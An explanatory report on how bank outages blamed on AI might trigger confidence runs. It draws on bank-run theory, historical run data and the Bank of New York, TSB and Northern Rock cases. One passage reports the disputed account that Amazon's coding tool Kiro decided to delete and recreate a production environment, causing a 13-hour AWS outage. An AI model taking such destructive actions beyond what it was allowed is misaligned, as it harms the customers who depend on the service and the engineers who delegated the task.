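# How Confidence Runs Could Follow an Infrastructure Failure Blamed on AI

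## What is a confidence run, and what does it mean to blame AI for an outage?

A confidence run happens when many of a bank's depositors and other creditors withdraw or move their money at once because they doubt they will be able to get it later. The familiar version is the bank run, with depositors queuing outside a branch. An outage is a period in which a bank or payment system cannot serve its customers, whatever its financial health. A software fault can shut down a bank with excellent finances, but a customer who cannot log in has to guess whether the cause is technical or financial.

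Some of those guesses now involve artificial intelligence. When several of the largest US banks had outages in the same week of November 2026, executives, officials and journalists all mentioned AI in their explanations, but they did not all mean the same thing. An AI attribution is any public claim, true or false, that AI caused or contributed to an outage. Whether such a claim could help turn an outage into a run depends first on what a bank does with deposits.

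### Short of cash, or short of assets

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) explains that deposits usually supply most of a bank's funds, and that the bank keeps a fraction of them to meet withdrawals and lends or invests the rest. Depositors can withdraw their money at full value at any time, and according to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, they are paid on a first-come, first-served basis. This works as long as only a few depositors withdraw on any one day.

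A bank can be illiquid or insolvent, and the Federal Reserve's *What is the difference between a bank's liquidity and its capital?* explains the difference with a household comparison. Liquidity is the ability to pay what is due now. A family uses the money in its checking account, while a bank uses cash, reserves at the central bank, and government bonds that it can sell quickly. Solvency means having assets worth more than debts, and the surplus is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses. A family with a paid-off house and an empty checking account cannot pay the plumber today, but it is still solvent.

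A hypothetical bank shows the difference between illiquidity and insolvency. It has $100 million of assets, made up of $10 million in cash, $15 million in government bonds and $75 million in loans. It owes depositors and other creditors $90 million, so its capital is $10 million. If customers ask for $30 million this afternoon, the bank can raise only $25 million from its cash and bonds, so it is solvent but illiquid. If instead nobody withdraws anything but a fifth of the loans turn out to be worthless, the bank has assets of $85 million against debts of $90 million. It is then insolvent, though it could still pay out $25 million today without any customer noticing a problem.

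A shortage of cash can also become a shortage of assets. If the bank has to sell good loans in a hurry for 80 cents on the dollar, every dollar it raises costs it 25 cents of capital, and after raising $40 million that way it has no capital left. Krogstrup and her coauthors emphasize speed because a slow drain leaves time to borrow elsewhere or sell assets at a fair price. Brookings' *Bank Liquidity Requirements* says a solvent bank can "die a sudden death" if its funders lose confidence. Such failures are probably less common than those caused by insolvency. *Bank Failures* (2026), a New York Fed discussion paper on the long historical record, traces most failures to insolvency, with runs mainly finishing off banks that were already weak.

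### Who can leave

Some creditors have much more to fear than others. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of legal ownership, which covers most households in full. Deposits above the limit are uninsured and mostly belong to businesses, nonprofits and wealthy individuals. A company that keeps $5 million at one bank to pay its staff has $4.75 million uninsured. Uninsured money made up 43.3% of deposits at US commercial banks at the end of 2025, down from a 20-year peak of 47.4% in late 2021 but up from 40.7% in mid-2024, according to *Banking Analytics* (Neely, 2026). *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) reports that a group of community banks plans to offer insurance above the FDIC limit, and that skeptics point to the spotty history of such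 schemes.

Banks also raise wholesale funding, which is short-term money from companies, money market funds and other financial institutions. Huang and Ratnovski (2010), in *The Dark Side of Bank Wholesale Funding*, list its common forms, including large certificates of deposit, commercial paper (short-term corporate IOUs) and repurchase agreements, in which the bank sells securities and promises to buy them back. The bank usually needs the lender to renew the loan every few days, weeks or months. Household deposits move more slowly, because insurance removes most of the reason to worry and switching banks is inconvenient. Total withdrawals are also easy to predict, because thousands of customers withdraw for unrelated personal reasons.

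Money leaves a bank through payments, and an outage can interrupt a payment between its two parts, transfer and settlement. The glossary of the CPMI, the international committee of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, defines a payment as the payer's transfer of a monetary claim, such as a deposit balance, to the payee. Settlement is the discharge of the obligation. Some systems settle each transfer individually in real time, while others settle only the net difference between banks at fixed times. If a system stops between transfer and settlement, the payer may see the money gone while the payee sees nothing arrive. Nobody has lost anything at that point, but neither the payer nor the payee can confirm that.

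### Four things people do when confidence falls

The most common response today is to move money to another bank. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, describes depositors in modern runs wiring their money elsewhere. Its payments data show that 22 banks suffered runs in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. The abstract, reproduced in Complex Systems' *The banking crisis, two years later*, attributes those runs to a small number of large depositors. A wire takes money out of the sending bank but not out of the banking system, because the receiving bank gains the same amount and could in principle lend it back. *10 Years after Northern Rock* (2017), a look back at the British run of 2007, points out that customers once waited nearly a week for money to arrive through the old BACS system and can now get it instantly, with no visible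 queue.

Taking out cash is different because banknotes leave the banking system. It is also slow, since cash machines have withdrawal limits and branches stock only so many notes. A branch may run out of notes on a busy afternoon even though the bank has no other shortage of funds. People who withdraw cash during an outage often just want to buy groceries while cards are down, and haven't lost confidence in the bank.

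Some customers only stop using a payment method. Someone who switches from a payment app back to a debit card leaves their deposit in the bank, which loses perhaps a fee. Abandoning a payment method can still cause a loss of cash in two cases. The app's operator owes customers any balance held in the app, so it loses cash when they withdraw that balance. A troubled bank also loses cash if payers elsewhere stop sending money to it while its own customers keep making payments, even if nobody closes an account.

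The least visible response is to stop lending to the bank, by declining to renew a loan when it matures. Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that most people remember for its queues of depositors, is the classic case. By the summer of 2007 only 23% of its funding came from retail deposits. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) shows that its short-term funding began to dry up in August and that its managers alerted regulators on August 13. The queues formed a month later, on September 14, after the Bank of England had announced emergency support. Between June and December its wholesale funding fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion, and its retail deposits fell from £24.4 billion to £10.5 billion. Together those falls come to about £29 billion, more than half of it wholesale funding, and very close to the £28.5 billion that the Bank of England had lent it by the end of the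 year.

Huang and Ratnovski explain why professional lenders might withdraw quickly. In their model, a lender can pay to investigate a bank or rely on a free but unreliable public signal, such as a fall in the share price. A lender who expects to be repaid before everyone else has less reason to investigate and more reason to withdraw on bad news, even when the news is mostly noise. They were not writing about outages, but an outage is also a free, public and noisy signal.

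### Why an outage looks like insolvency

Customers see a bank's login page, not its balance sheet. *Mysterious mass bank outage locks customers out of their accounts* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the message was "Please try back later". A bank with a broken server, a bank out of cash and a bank that regulators had just closed could all have shown the same message, though their situations have little in common.

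| | What has gone wrong | What the customer notices | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Systems cannot process requests; the money is usually untouched | Error pages, declined cards | Repairing and restarting the systems |
| Shortage of liquidity | Good assets, too little cash today | Slow or refused withdrawals | A loan against those assets, or time |
| Insolvency | Debts exceed assets | Often nothing until the bank closes | New capital, a sale to a stronger bank, or closure |

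The confusion is understandable. Someone who has to pay rent today and can't reach their account is short of liquidity, even if the bank is not. Some people go further and take the outage to mean that the bank has run out of money. During the November outages, a blog post by Nez (2026) made that claim in its headline, *Chase Branches Are Reportedly Out of Money Following Bank Outages*. The post is no evidence about Chase, but it shows someone drawing the inference in public. Customers may also suspect that the bank cut off access on purpose. *10 Years after Northern Rock* raises the possibility that a bank might switch off its online service during a run, and a customer who has heard of this can't tell whether an outage is a fault or deliberate.

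An error page is weak evidence that a bank is failing, but it can still give a large depositor reason to move money. Suppose that in a given week one bank in 10,000 is about to fail, that every failing bank shows its customers an error page, and that one sound bank in 100 does too because of some ordinary fault. These numbers are made up and lean toward alarm, yet a customer who sees the page should still put the chance that the bank is failing at only about 1%. A household with $3,000 in the account can ignore that risk because the insurer covers all of it. The company with $4.75 million uninsured might expect to lose a tenth of that sum in a failure, and 1% of that loss is roughly $4,700, far more than the price of a wire. So a careful treasurer could reasonably move the money as soon as the service comes back, even though the bank is about 99% likely to be sound.

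In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) worried that large wholesale depositors might run after events such as theft, corrupted data or simply a loss of access to their deposits. They found that the twelve large US institutions they studied held enough liquid assets to cover the wholesale outflows of a relatively extreme cyber run.

### Five meanings of "AI caused it"

Most literally, blaming AI for an outage means that an AI system was running part of the service and failed. Suppose a bank lets a model decide which payments look fraudulent. The model starts flagging payroll transfers, and thousands of people don't get their wages. If other banks rent the same model, the failure is evidence about them too. A fault, supplier or model that several banks have in common is a shared weakness.

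AI can also break a service that contains no AI if someone uses it to write or approve a change. The best-known dispute about this concerns a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the coding tool Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An AWS spokesperson blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The OECD's incident tracker classes the outage as an AI incident in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), though the summary there is AI-generated. The dispute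 seems to be more about blame than about what happened. If a person gave a tool too much access and the tool then deleted something, "user error" and "AI did it" are both partly right.

Blaming AI can also mean claiming that attackers used it to bring the service down, which is more alarming because an attacker may also steal money or alter records. On November 17, 2026, Fortune ran a headline about bank accounts "under attack from rogue AI". The next day, the same magazine published *'A failure of implementation'*, in which Forlini (2026) reported that officials had made clear the outages did not come from a coordinated cyberattack.

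She instead described AI finding flaws and hurried repairs breaking the service. Advanced models now discover software vulnerabilities faster than engineers can safely fix them, and the engineers rush because attackers have similar models. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave this explanation of the November trouble and added that customers' money was safe. An outage like this can happen without AI touching the bank's systems, though AI may also have written the repair. Banks can still share the weakness, because many are patching under the same pressure at the same time, but they can deal with it by testing more and patching more slowly.

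Finally, AI may have played no part in the outage. Suppose an engineer forgets to renew a security certificate, the login page fails, and a widely shared post blames a chatbot. Depositors who believe the post will act on it even though it is false.

Actual news stories mix these meanings. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the outages to AI in its headline, but to updates meant to keep out AI-equipped hackers in the article itself. Specialists who agree on the sequence of events still disagree about what to call it. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches", and called the result a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered it an unavoidable stage of cleaning up old software, like closing a bridge to mend a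 crack.

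## Why do depositors run, and can a run bring down a sound bank?

A treasurer with $4.75 million of uninsured money might move it after an outage because there is a small chance the bank is failing. She has a further reason if she thinks other treasurers are moving theirs. Their withdrawals use up the bank's cash and force it to sell assets at poor prices, and those who wait share what is left. Each treasurer's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do.

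Diamond and Dybvig modeled this guessing in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), and much later work on runs either extends or challenges their model. They concluded that a run can do real economic damage even when nothing else is wrong. The historical evidence, which improved a lot in 2026, suggests that this is possible but rare, and that banks with strong finances nearly always survive runs.

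### A hundred depositors

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, worked through the model with small numbers. A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank at date 0. The bank puts the money into a slow investment, which is worth 2 per unit if held until date 2 but only 1 if cashed in at date 1. Twenty-five depositors will need their money at date 1 and the other 75 can wait, but nobody knows in advance who will be in which group. Depositors later learn which group they are in, but the bank can't check, so it has to pay anyone who claims to need the money at date 1, including those who could wait.

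People who bought the slow investment themselves would get 1 if they needed money early and 2 if they didn't, an average of 1.75. The bank pays 1.28 early or 1.81 late, an average of 1.68, but cautious people prefer it because they get more if they need money early. Diamond represents this caution with the utility function 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount a person can spend. Investing alone gives an expected utility of 0.375, and using the bank gives 0.391. With this function, the ideal late payment is √2 times the early one, and 1.28 and 1.81 are the only amounts that keep that ratio and use up the bank's money exactly.

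If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 units to pay them. The remaining 68 double to 136, and the 75 people who waited get 1.81 each. Every extra early withdrawal costs the bank 1.28 of assets that would have doubled. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each person who waits gets

(1 − 1.28f) × 2 / (1 − f).

| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank cashes in | Value of the rest at date 2 | Payment to each person who waits |
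|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 136.0 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 97.6 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 73.0 | 54.1 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 76.8 | 46.4 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 89.6 | 20.8 | 0.69 |

Waiting makes sense as long as it pays more than 1.28, which it does when 56 depositors withdraw but not when 57 do. The exact tipping point is 56.25%. If a larger share of depositors withdraws, each remaining depositor does better to withdraw too.

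So two outcomes can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors leave their money in and only 25 people withdraw. If everyone expects all 100 to withdraw, all 100 try to. The bank then pays 78 people in full, gives the next one the last 0.16, and has nothing for the remaining 21. This happens even though its investments were good throughout and every depositor acted sensibly given what the others were doing.

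Small worries don't start a run. Diamond notes that someone who expects 27% of depositors to withdraw will still wait. For a run to start, nearly all depositors must raise the share they expect to withdraw from about 25% to more than 56% at once, which takes a signal that nearly all of them see and believe the others have seen. His example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even people who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to act on it. He adds that sunspots could cause a run if everyone believed they did, and economists now use "sunspot" for any signal that affects an outcome it is otherwise unrelated to.

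The signal doesn't have to be relevant to the bank's soundness, because it works only through what depositors expect of each other. In this model, a false post blaming a chatbot for an outage could start a run just as an accurate report of loan losses could, provided enough people saw it and thought it would frighten the rest. Experimenters have tested irrelevant signals in the laboratory. The model shows that a run on a sound bank is possible, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is.

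It also leaves out two features of real banks. They can borrow against assets that will be worth 2 later instead of cashing them in for 1, and they have deposit insurance. Suppose that some of the 100 depositors are insured and that insured depositors who can wait always do. Then the only people who might withdraw early are the 25 who need the money and the uninsured people among the other 75. Their total can pass the tipping point only if more than about 42% of depositors are uninsured. Below that share, too few people have a reason to withdraw for a rumour to start a run.

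### Weak banks and long queues

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) objected in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that the original model gives no way to calculate the probability of a run. They made it possible to calculate by changing what depositors know. In their version, nobody knows exactly how good the bank's assets are, and each depositor has slightly inaccurate private information about them.

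A depositor with a terrible impression of the bank withdraws whatever the others do, because she expects it to fail anyway, and one with an excellent impression stays whatever the others do. Someone whose impression is a little better than terrible knows that impressions vary, so plenty of others probably have terrible ones and are leaving, and that is enough to make her leave too. Her leaving gives someone slightly more optimistic a reason to go, and so on up the scale. The same reasoning works downward from the optimists, and the two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of bank quality, below which depositors run and above which they stay.

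Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) give a simple way to find that level in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*. The hypothetical bank has $25 million of cash and bonds, $75 million of loans and $90 million of debts, so its loans have to bring in $65 million. If nobody runs, the bank can pay everyone as long as the loans are worth at least 87 cents on the dollar. But if a run forces the bank to close, and closing in a hurry destroys a fifth of the loans' value, the loans would have to be worth 108 cents on the dollar before the closure for creditors to be repaid in full. If the loans are worth between 87 and 108 cents, the bank is solvent unless depositors run.

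Diamond and Dybvig's model allows a run anywhere in that band, for any reason or none. Goldstein and Pauzner put the threshold at one point inside it. If that point is 95 cents, a bank whose loans are worth 93 cents will fail in a run even though it could have paid everyone given time, but a bank whose loans are worth full face value will not. So a run can destroy a solvent bank, but only one already fairly close to insolvency. The risk also depends heavily on how much value a hurried closure destroys. If it destroys a tenth of the loans' value instead of a fifth, the top of the band falls from 108 cents to 96, and a bank with loans worth face value is out of danger.

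By this argument, a false and irrelevant claim that AI caused an outage shouldn't bring down a bank well above the threshold, but that depends on depositors having slightly different private impressions. Diamond points out that people who see different news can't tell whether others are panicking. A headline on every customer's phone is closer to his newspaper story, and with a signal that public, it is less clear that a single threshold still applies.

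V. V. Chari and Ravi Jagannathan (1988) modelled how depositors interpret each other's behaviour. In their model, some depositors learn early how the bank's loans are doing, while others know nothing and watch the queue. A long queue may mean that the informed depositors have had bad news, or that a lot of people happen to need cash that day. The uninformed depositors can't tell which, so they sometimes join a queue that formed for harmless reasons. An outage could easily produce such a queue, because customers who couldn't pay their bills during it will all try again when the service comes back.

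Correia and colleagues identify a testable difference between these theories. In the standard versions of the models of Diamond and Dybvig and of Goldstein and Pauzner, a run always ends in failure. But if depositors run because they misread a queue, the bank is still healthy and can survive if it can prove it. So it matters whether strong banks have suffered runs and what happened to them afterwards.

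### Nearly four thousand runs in old newspapers

Until recently nobody had a good record of runs that banks survived. Official files list closures, so they omit banks that faced a run but paid everyone and stayed open. Researchers therefore mostly studied banks that failed. Correia and colleagues used newspapers to build a record that includes the survivors. They used keywords and a cheap language model to cut about 372 million digitized articles to 801,000. More capable models then extracted the bank, the date and the event from each article, and three models classified each episode from its clippings by vote.

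Liberty Street Economics' *Using AI to Let History Speak About Bank Runs* (2026), a blog post by the same three economists, explains why keywords weren't enough. Reporters wrote that depositors were "clamoring for their money" without using the word "run", and many articles used the word in other senses, as in "runs for office". To check their database, the economists hired eight undergraduates to search newspapers by hand for a month. It contained 94% of the runs on national banks (those with a federal charter) that the students found.

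The result is a list of 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, before federal deposit insurance took hold. The bank survived in 2,074 of them and failed in 1,910. The database also contains 10,341 failures, so more than four-fifths of failures had no recorded run. The economists could add balance sheets for the 1,280 runs on national banks. They combined the items that best predict failure, such as low retained profits and heavy use of expensive borrowed money, into one score of financial strength.

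Weak banks had more runs. In a given year, about 1.1% of banks in the weakest tenth suffered one, against less than 0.25% in the strongest tenth. The effect of a run differed far more, raising the weakest banks' chance of failing that year by 59 percentage points and the strongest banks' by about 10. The effect on sound banks is probably smaller than 10 points, because some banks that looked strong on paper had hidden fraud or losses not yet recorded in their accounts.

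Balance sheets predicted failures much better than they predicted runs. Given one bank that failed and one that didn't, a score based on balance sheets would pick out the failed bank 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 69% for runs and only 62% for runs that the bank survived. News explains most of the rest. Runs became more common after the stock market fell, and a run at another bank in the same city raised a bank's chance of a run in the following year by about 3.5 percentage points, from a base of 0.4%. Runs that coincided with one at a neighbouring bank were 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure, as we would expect if nervous depositors sometimes ran on healthy banks by mistake. About 30% of those banks still failed, so many of the depositors were right to worry.

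The economists found 53 runs at national banks that began with false information, the closest thing in these records to a pure sunspot. In one, newspapers confused the First National Bank of Minneapolis with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that the Minneapolis bank had suspended payments. In another, a crowd gathered at a Los Angeles bank in 1910 to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and passers-by mistook the crowd for a run and started a real one. False-information runs raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 for other runs. No bank in the strongest third failed after a false-information run.

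That is good evidence against the more alarming reading of Diamond and Dybvig, but the sample is small. An 11-point increase across 53 runs is about six additional failures, and there may have been fewer than twenty strong banks in the group. Even with no failures among so few banks, the true failure rate could be several percent.

The First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, closed in January 1924 after a heavy run that several newspapers blamed on a false rumour. Examiners then judged all of its assets doubtful, and depositors eventually got back 29 cents on the dollar. A fire sale can't easily explain a loss that large, since the hypothetical bank above could sell all its loans for 80 cents on the dollar and still repay its creditors 94% of what it owed them. The bank was insolvent even though the rumour was false, and the run only determined when it closed.

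*Bank Failures*, a review by the same three economists, also rests its case for insolvency partly on low recovery rates and examiners' post-mortems. Correia and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the low recoveries, that receivership itself (the official process of winding a bank up) destroyed most of the value. Receivership would have to destroy an implausible amount to account for cases like Clovis, but for banks that lost 10 or 15 cents on the dollar, it is harder to tell whether receivership caused the loss.

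Their comparison of failures with and without runs is partly compatible with Goldstein and Pauzner's argument. Banks that failed without a run had worse finances than banks that failed with one, so runs may have brought down a few banks that were a little healthier. But the difference was modest and both groups had been deteriorating for years, so a run might have made the difference between surviving and failing for only a fairly narrow set of banks.

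Strong banks survived partly by doing things that the bank in Diamond's example can't. They borrowed from other banks, their owners put in more money, and some had cash delivered to the front door for depositors to see. In about 28% of the runs that banks survived, the bank closed temporarily, often while examiners went through its books. In Diamond's model, a believable promise to stop paying after 25 withdrawals would prevent a run, since anyone who waited would be sure of 1.81. In practice, banks that closed and reopened lost deposits equal to about 15% of their assets and had not recovered them five years later, while banks that stayed open lost about 5% and did recover. The closures probably followed more severe runs, which would explain some of the gap. But Correia and colleagues also suggest that closing may itself have reduced customers' confidence in a bank, and an outage also closes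 a bank, though not by choice.

Newspapers probably missed runs at small banks, especially those that came to nothing, although the main result is similar when the economists look only at large banks. The count is also still changing. The blog post of July 7, 2026, listed 1,515 runs that ended in failure, and the revised paper a week later listed 1,910, which raised their share of all runs from 44% to 48%. The claim that most runs did not end in failure is therefore only narrowly correct, but the contrast between weak and strong banks is far too large for such revisions to cast doubt on it.

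It is less clear whether the findings apply today. Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, about 35% of runs ended in failure. Between 1914 and 1928, 60% did. The economists offer two explanations. The Fed may have prevented panics at healthy banks, so that the remaining runs were mostly on banks that could not be saved. Or it may have displaced the clearinghouses, associations of local banks that used to lend to members and vouch for them. If the second explanation is right, the earlier survival rate depended partly on institutions that no longer exist, though deposit insurance and emergency lending now do much of what they did. Money also moves faster now. Krogstrup and colleagues call the speed of the 2023 withdrawals unprecedented, so a strong bank today may have less time to show that it is sound than the banks in the historical newspaper reports had.

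### Silicon Valley Bank and its neighbours

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, fits the view that runs follow weakness. The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* summarise research showing that the banks that failed that month had lost heavily on long-term securities, which fell in value as interest rates rose. These losses pushed the banks toward insolvency.

But weakness of that kind was common. Cipriani and colleagues, citing another team's estimates, note that about one bank in ten had larger losses of this kind than Silicon Valley Bank, and most of those banks did not fail. Silicon Valley Bank was much more unusual in its depositors, since it ranked in the top 1% of banks for uninsured deposits. The losses gave depositors a reason to doubt the bank, and almost all of them had to care whether the others were leaving because they lacked insurance. That combination fits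 Goldstein and Pauzner's account well. It is less clear what would have happened without the run. The bank could have held its securities to maturity and received their full value, but it would have had to pay more and more to keep its depositors in the meantime.

Depositors then took Silicon Valley Bank's failure as a signal about other banks, and social media may have helped spread the alarm. Cipriani and colleagues traced what followed using the Federal Reserve's confidential records of transfers between banks. Among the 663 banks that send the most wire payments, they counted a run when a bank's daily net outflow was more than five standard deviations above its normal level. Five banks met that test on Friday, March 10, and 19 did on Monday, March 13, some for the second time. Most of Friday's outflows came after the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. A few banks lost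 as much as 10% of their assets in a day. The runs were over by March 14, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024).

Relatively few depositors took part in the runs. At banks suffering runs, the dollar value of outgoing payments was about three times larger than normal, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. Payments through the system that handles payrolls and household transfers barely changed. At Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, 1,600 withdrawals took out $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. Most of the money withdrawn on the Friday Silicon Valley Bank failed went to the very largest banks, and Cipriani and colleagues added in a 2026 revision that some of it left the banking system altogether. If an AI headline alarmed depositors, the threat to a bank would therefore probably come from a few hundred corporate treasurers. Millions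 of other account holders may be alarmed too, without moving enough money to matter.

The banks that suffered runs were weaker on average. They held less cash and capital, and 49% of their deposits were uninsured, against 39% at other banks. But the two groups overlapped considerably when Cipriani and colleagues compared them on cash, capital, uninsured deposits and losses on securities. Nine of the 22 banks that suffered runs were not in the worst tenth on any of these measures. Another 37 banks were in the worst tenth on at least two but did not suffer runs. Weak banks that escaped a run had no unusual outflows.

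The economists describe this unexplained part as "largely a sun spot outcome", which may overstate the role of chance. The balance sheets they used date from the end of 2022, and their payment records don't identify customers, so they couldn't tell whether a bank's biggest depositors were, for instance, in the same industry and talking to each other. Some of what looks like chance may come from such connections. One of the best predictors of a run was whether a bank's shares were publicly traded. About 7.5% of publicly traded banks suffered a run, against 1% of the others, and the gap hardly changed after the economists accounted for differences in the banks' finances. Every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too. The same is true of an outage, which can also happen at a bank that isn't publicly traded.

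The 2023 evidence partly supports both sides. Weakness made banks vulnerable, but public news seems to have strongly influenced which of the vulnerable banks depositors left. Nearly all the banks that suffered runs survived, and they did so by borrowing. In the first week, the median bank that suffered a run lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets and took out new loans worth 4.5%, without selling its securities. By the end of June, the survivors had regained their share of deposits by paying about 0.4 percentage points more interest than other banks. Most of the emergency loans came from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and from the Federal Reserve. The survivors could reach those lenders within hours because their own systems and the payment systems were working that week.

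## Have past banking and payment outages led to runs?

Few banking or payment outages have led to anything like a run. Outages ought to be dangerous for banks, because a bank may not be able to reach its lenders during one as quickly as the banks that survived the runs of March 2023 did. In 1985 a computer failure left a large New York bank almost $30 billion overdrawn in one day, but depositors did not panic. In 2018 a British bank took more than seven months to recover from a failed IT project and stayed in business. The closest recent case to a run was in Russia, where a bank had its largest ever outflow of deposits in October 2026, the month that Ukrainian drones hit its parent company's data centres.

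### One night at the Bank of New York

The Bank of New York was one of four banks that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them on to buyers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. If $50 million of bonds arrived, the Fed immediately took $50 million out of the bank's account to pay the seller. When the bank passed the bonds on, the Fed put the $50 million back. The account was often overdrawn during the day, but usually not for long.

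Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, used congressional testimony and press reports to reconstruct the Bank of New York's 1985 computer failure. On Wednesday, November 20, the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its new software had a flaw that appeared at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database that recorded where to send each bond. On Thursday, bonds kept arriving and the Fed kept taking payment for them from the bank's account, but the bank couldn't send the bonds on and collect payment.

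Early on Thursday, the bank told the New York Fed only that it was still finishing the previous day's work. The Fed learned of a software problem at about 11:30 a.m., but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank couldn't deliver bonds. The overdraft had passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m., about twice the bank's total assets.

The New York Fed kept its transfer systems open into the early hours so that the bank could borrow elsewhere and deliver what it could. At 2:15 a.m. the Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, secured by customers' government bonds and the bank's own assets. The bank had miscalculated its position and ended the night another $1 billion overdrawn. On Friday it repaired its systems and repaid the money. The Fed charged 7.5% a year, so one night's interest on the loan came to about $4.7 million.

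An outage can leave a solvent bank short of cash even if nobody loses confidence in it, because payments can keep going out while the matching payments stop coming in. A clearing bank has very little time to fix the problem because it has to settle its account with the Fed every night.

The outage began to affect other firms on Friday. The bank had run up a further $2 billion overdraft by 11 a.m., and the New York Fed stopped accepting bond transfers for its account for about an hour and a half. Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, later testified that this reduced the "willingness and ability" of some other firms to transfer securities among themselves. Those firms' own systems were working. Some probably couldn't deliver bonds they were waiting to receive, while others may have held back until they knew more.

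Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, told Congress in *Statement by Paul A. Volcker* (1985) that the effects on markets had been "well contained". He said that if the Fed had refused to pay on the bank's behalf, other firms would have run short of cash and other banks would probably have gone into overdraft. He was defending his own institution's loan, but Friday's delay makes his account believable.

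### Seven months at TSB

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new IT platform in April 2018. According to FinTech Futures' *UK regulators fine TSB £48.6m over “operational resilience failings”*, the data transferred safely, but the platform failed immediately, disrupting branches, telephone banking, the website and the app for a "significant proportion" of customers. TSB did not return to normal until December 10.

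TSB received 225,492 complaints in the year after the move, equivalent to about 4.3% of its customers, and paid £32.7 million in redress. Complaints are a poor guide to withdrawals, though, since some people complain and stay while others leave without complaining. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million for managing the move poorly, not for any shortage of funds. Sam Woods, the Bank of England's head of bank supervision, said in the Bank's announcement that regulators expect firms to manage their operational resilience "as well as their financial resilience".

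Although TSB's customers had good reason to be angry, they had little reason to leave quickly. Most were households, and deposit insurance covered most or all of their savings. They could lose time and miss payments by staying, but they would not lose their savings, and other customers' departures did not make their position worse. Under those conditions, people change banks one at a time, at their own pace.

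### Northern Rock was short of money first

In September 2007, Northern Rock's website couldn't handle the number of customers trying to use it, and queues formed outside its branches. The outage did not cause the run, because short-term lenders had already been withdrawing their funding for weeks.

The overloaded website probably made the alarm worse. Savers who couldn't log in had to go to a branch to get their money out, so some people who would have moved their savings from home joined a public queue instead. Passers-by couldn't tell how many were there because of the bank's finances and how many because of its website. Depositors who judge a bank by the length of its queue, as in Chari and Jagannathan's model, would have become more worried whatever had caused it.

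In other crises too, people first doubted that banks could pay, and the payment problems followed. Payments between banks broke down this way in the American panics of the late 19th century and after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. Counting every crisis with disrupted payments as a run caused by an outage would reverse cause and effect in such cases.

### What banks lose after a cyberattack

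The *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used data on US banks from 2014 to 2022 to study whether incidents like these reduce deposits on average, which a few famous cases can't show. It estimates that about six quarters after a cyberattack, deposits at smaller banks (the bottom two-thirds by deposits) were about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. The fall was about the same for household deposits and for wholesale deposits (those of companies and other private institutions that don't take deposits themselves).

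The technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), explains the method. For each number of quarters h after an attack, from 0 to 8, the economists estimated an equation of this form:

ln D(t + h) − ln D(t − 1) = bank effect + quarter effect + γ(h) × attack(t) + controls + error

D is a bank's deposits, and attack(t) equals 1 if the bank suffered a malicious incident in quarter t and 0 otherwise. The left side is the growth in deposits since the quarter before the attack. The bank effect accounts for some banks always growing faster than others, and the quarter effect accounts for events that hit every bank at once, such as the pandemic. The controls cover the bank's recent deposit growth and any recent attacks. γ(h) is the estimated effect of the attack after h quarters. Attacks occurred in about 1% of the bank-quarters in the sample.

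Suppose the hypothetical bank with $90 million of debts owed all of it to depositors. Losing 5% of those deposits over a year and a half would mean losing $4.5 million, or about $750,000 a quarter, which its $10 million of cash would cover even if it did nothing else. The median bank that suffered a run in March 2023 lost about the same share in a single week, but a slower loss leaves a bank time to replace the money. Households and companies left at about the same rate after cyberattacks, whereas large depositors accounted for most of the 2023 runs. The losses after cyberattacks look much more like customers gradually switching banks than like a run.

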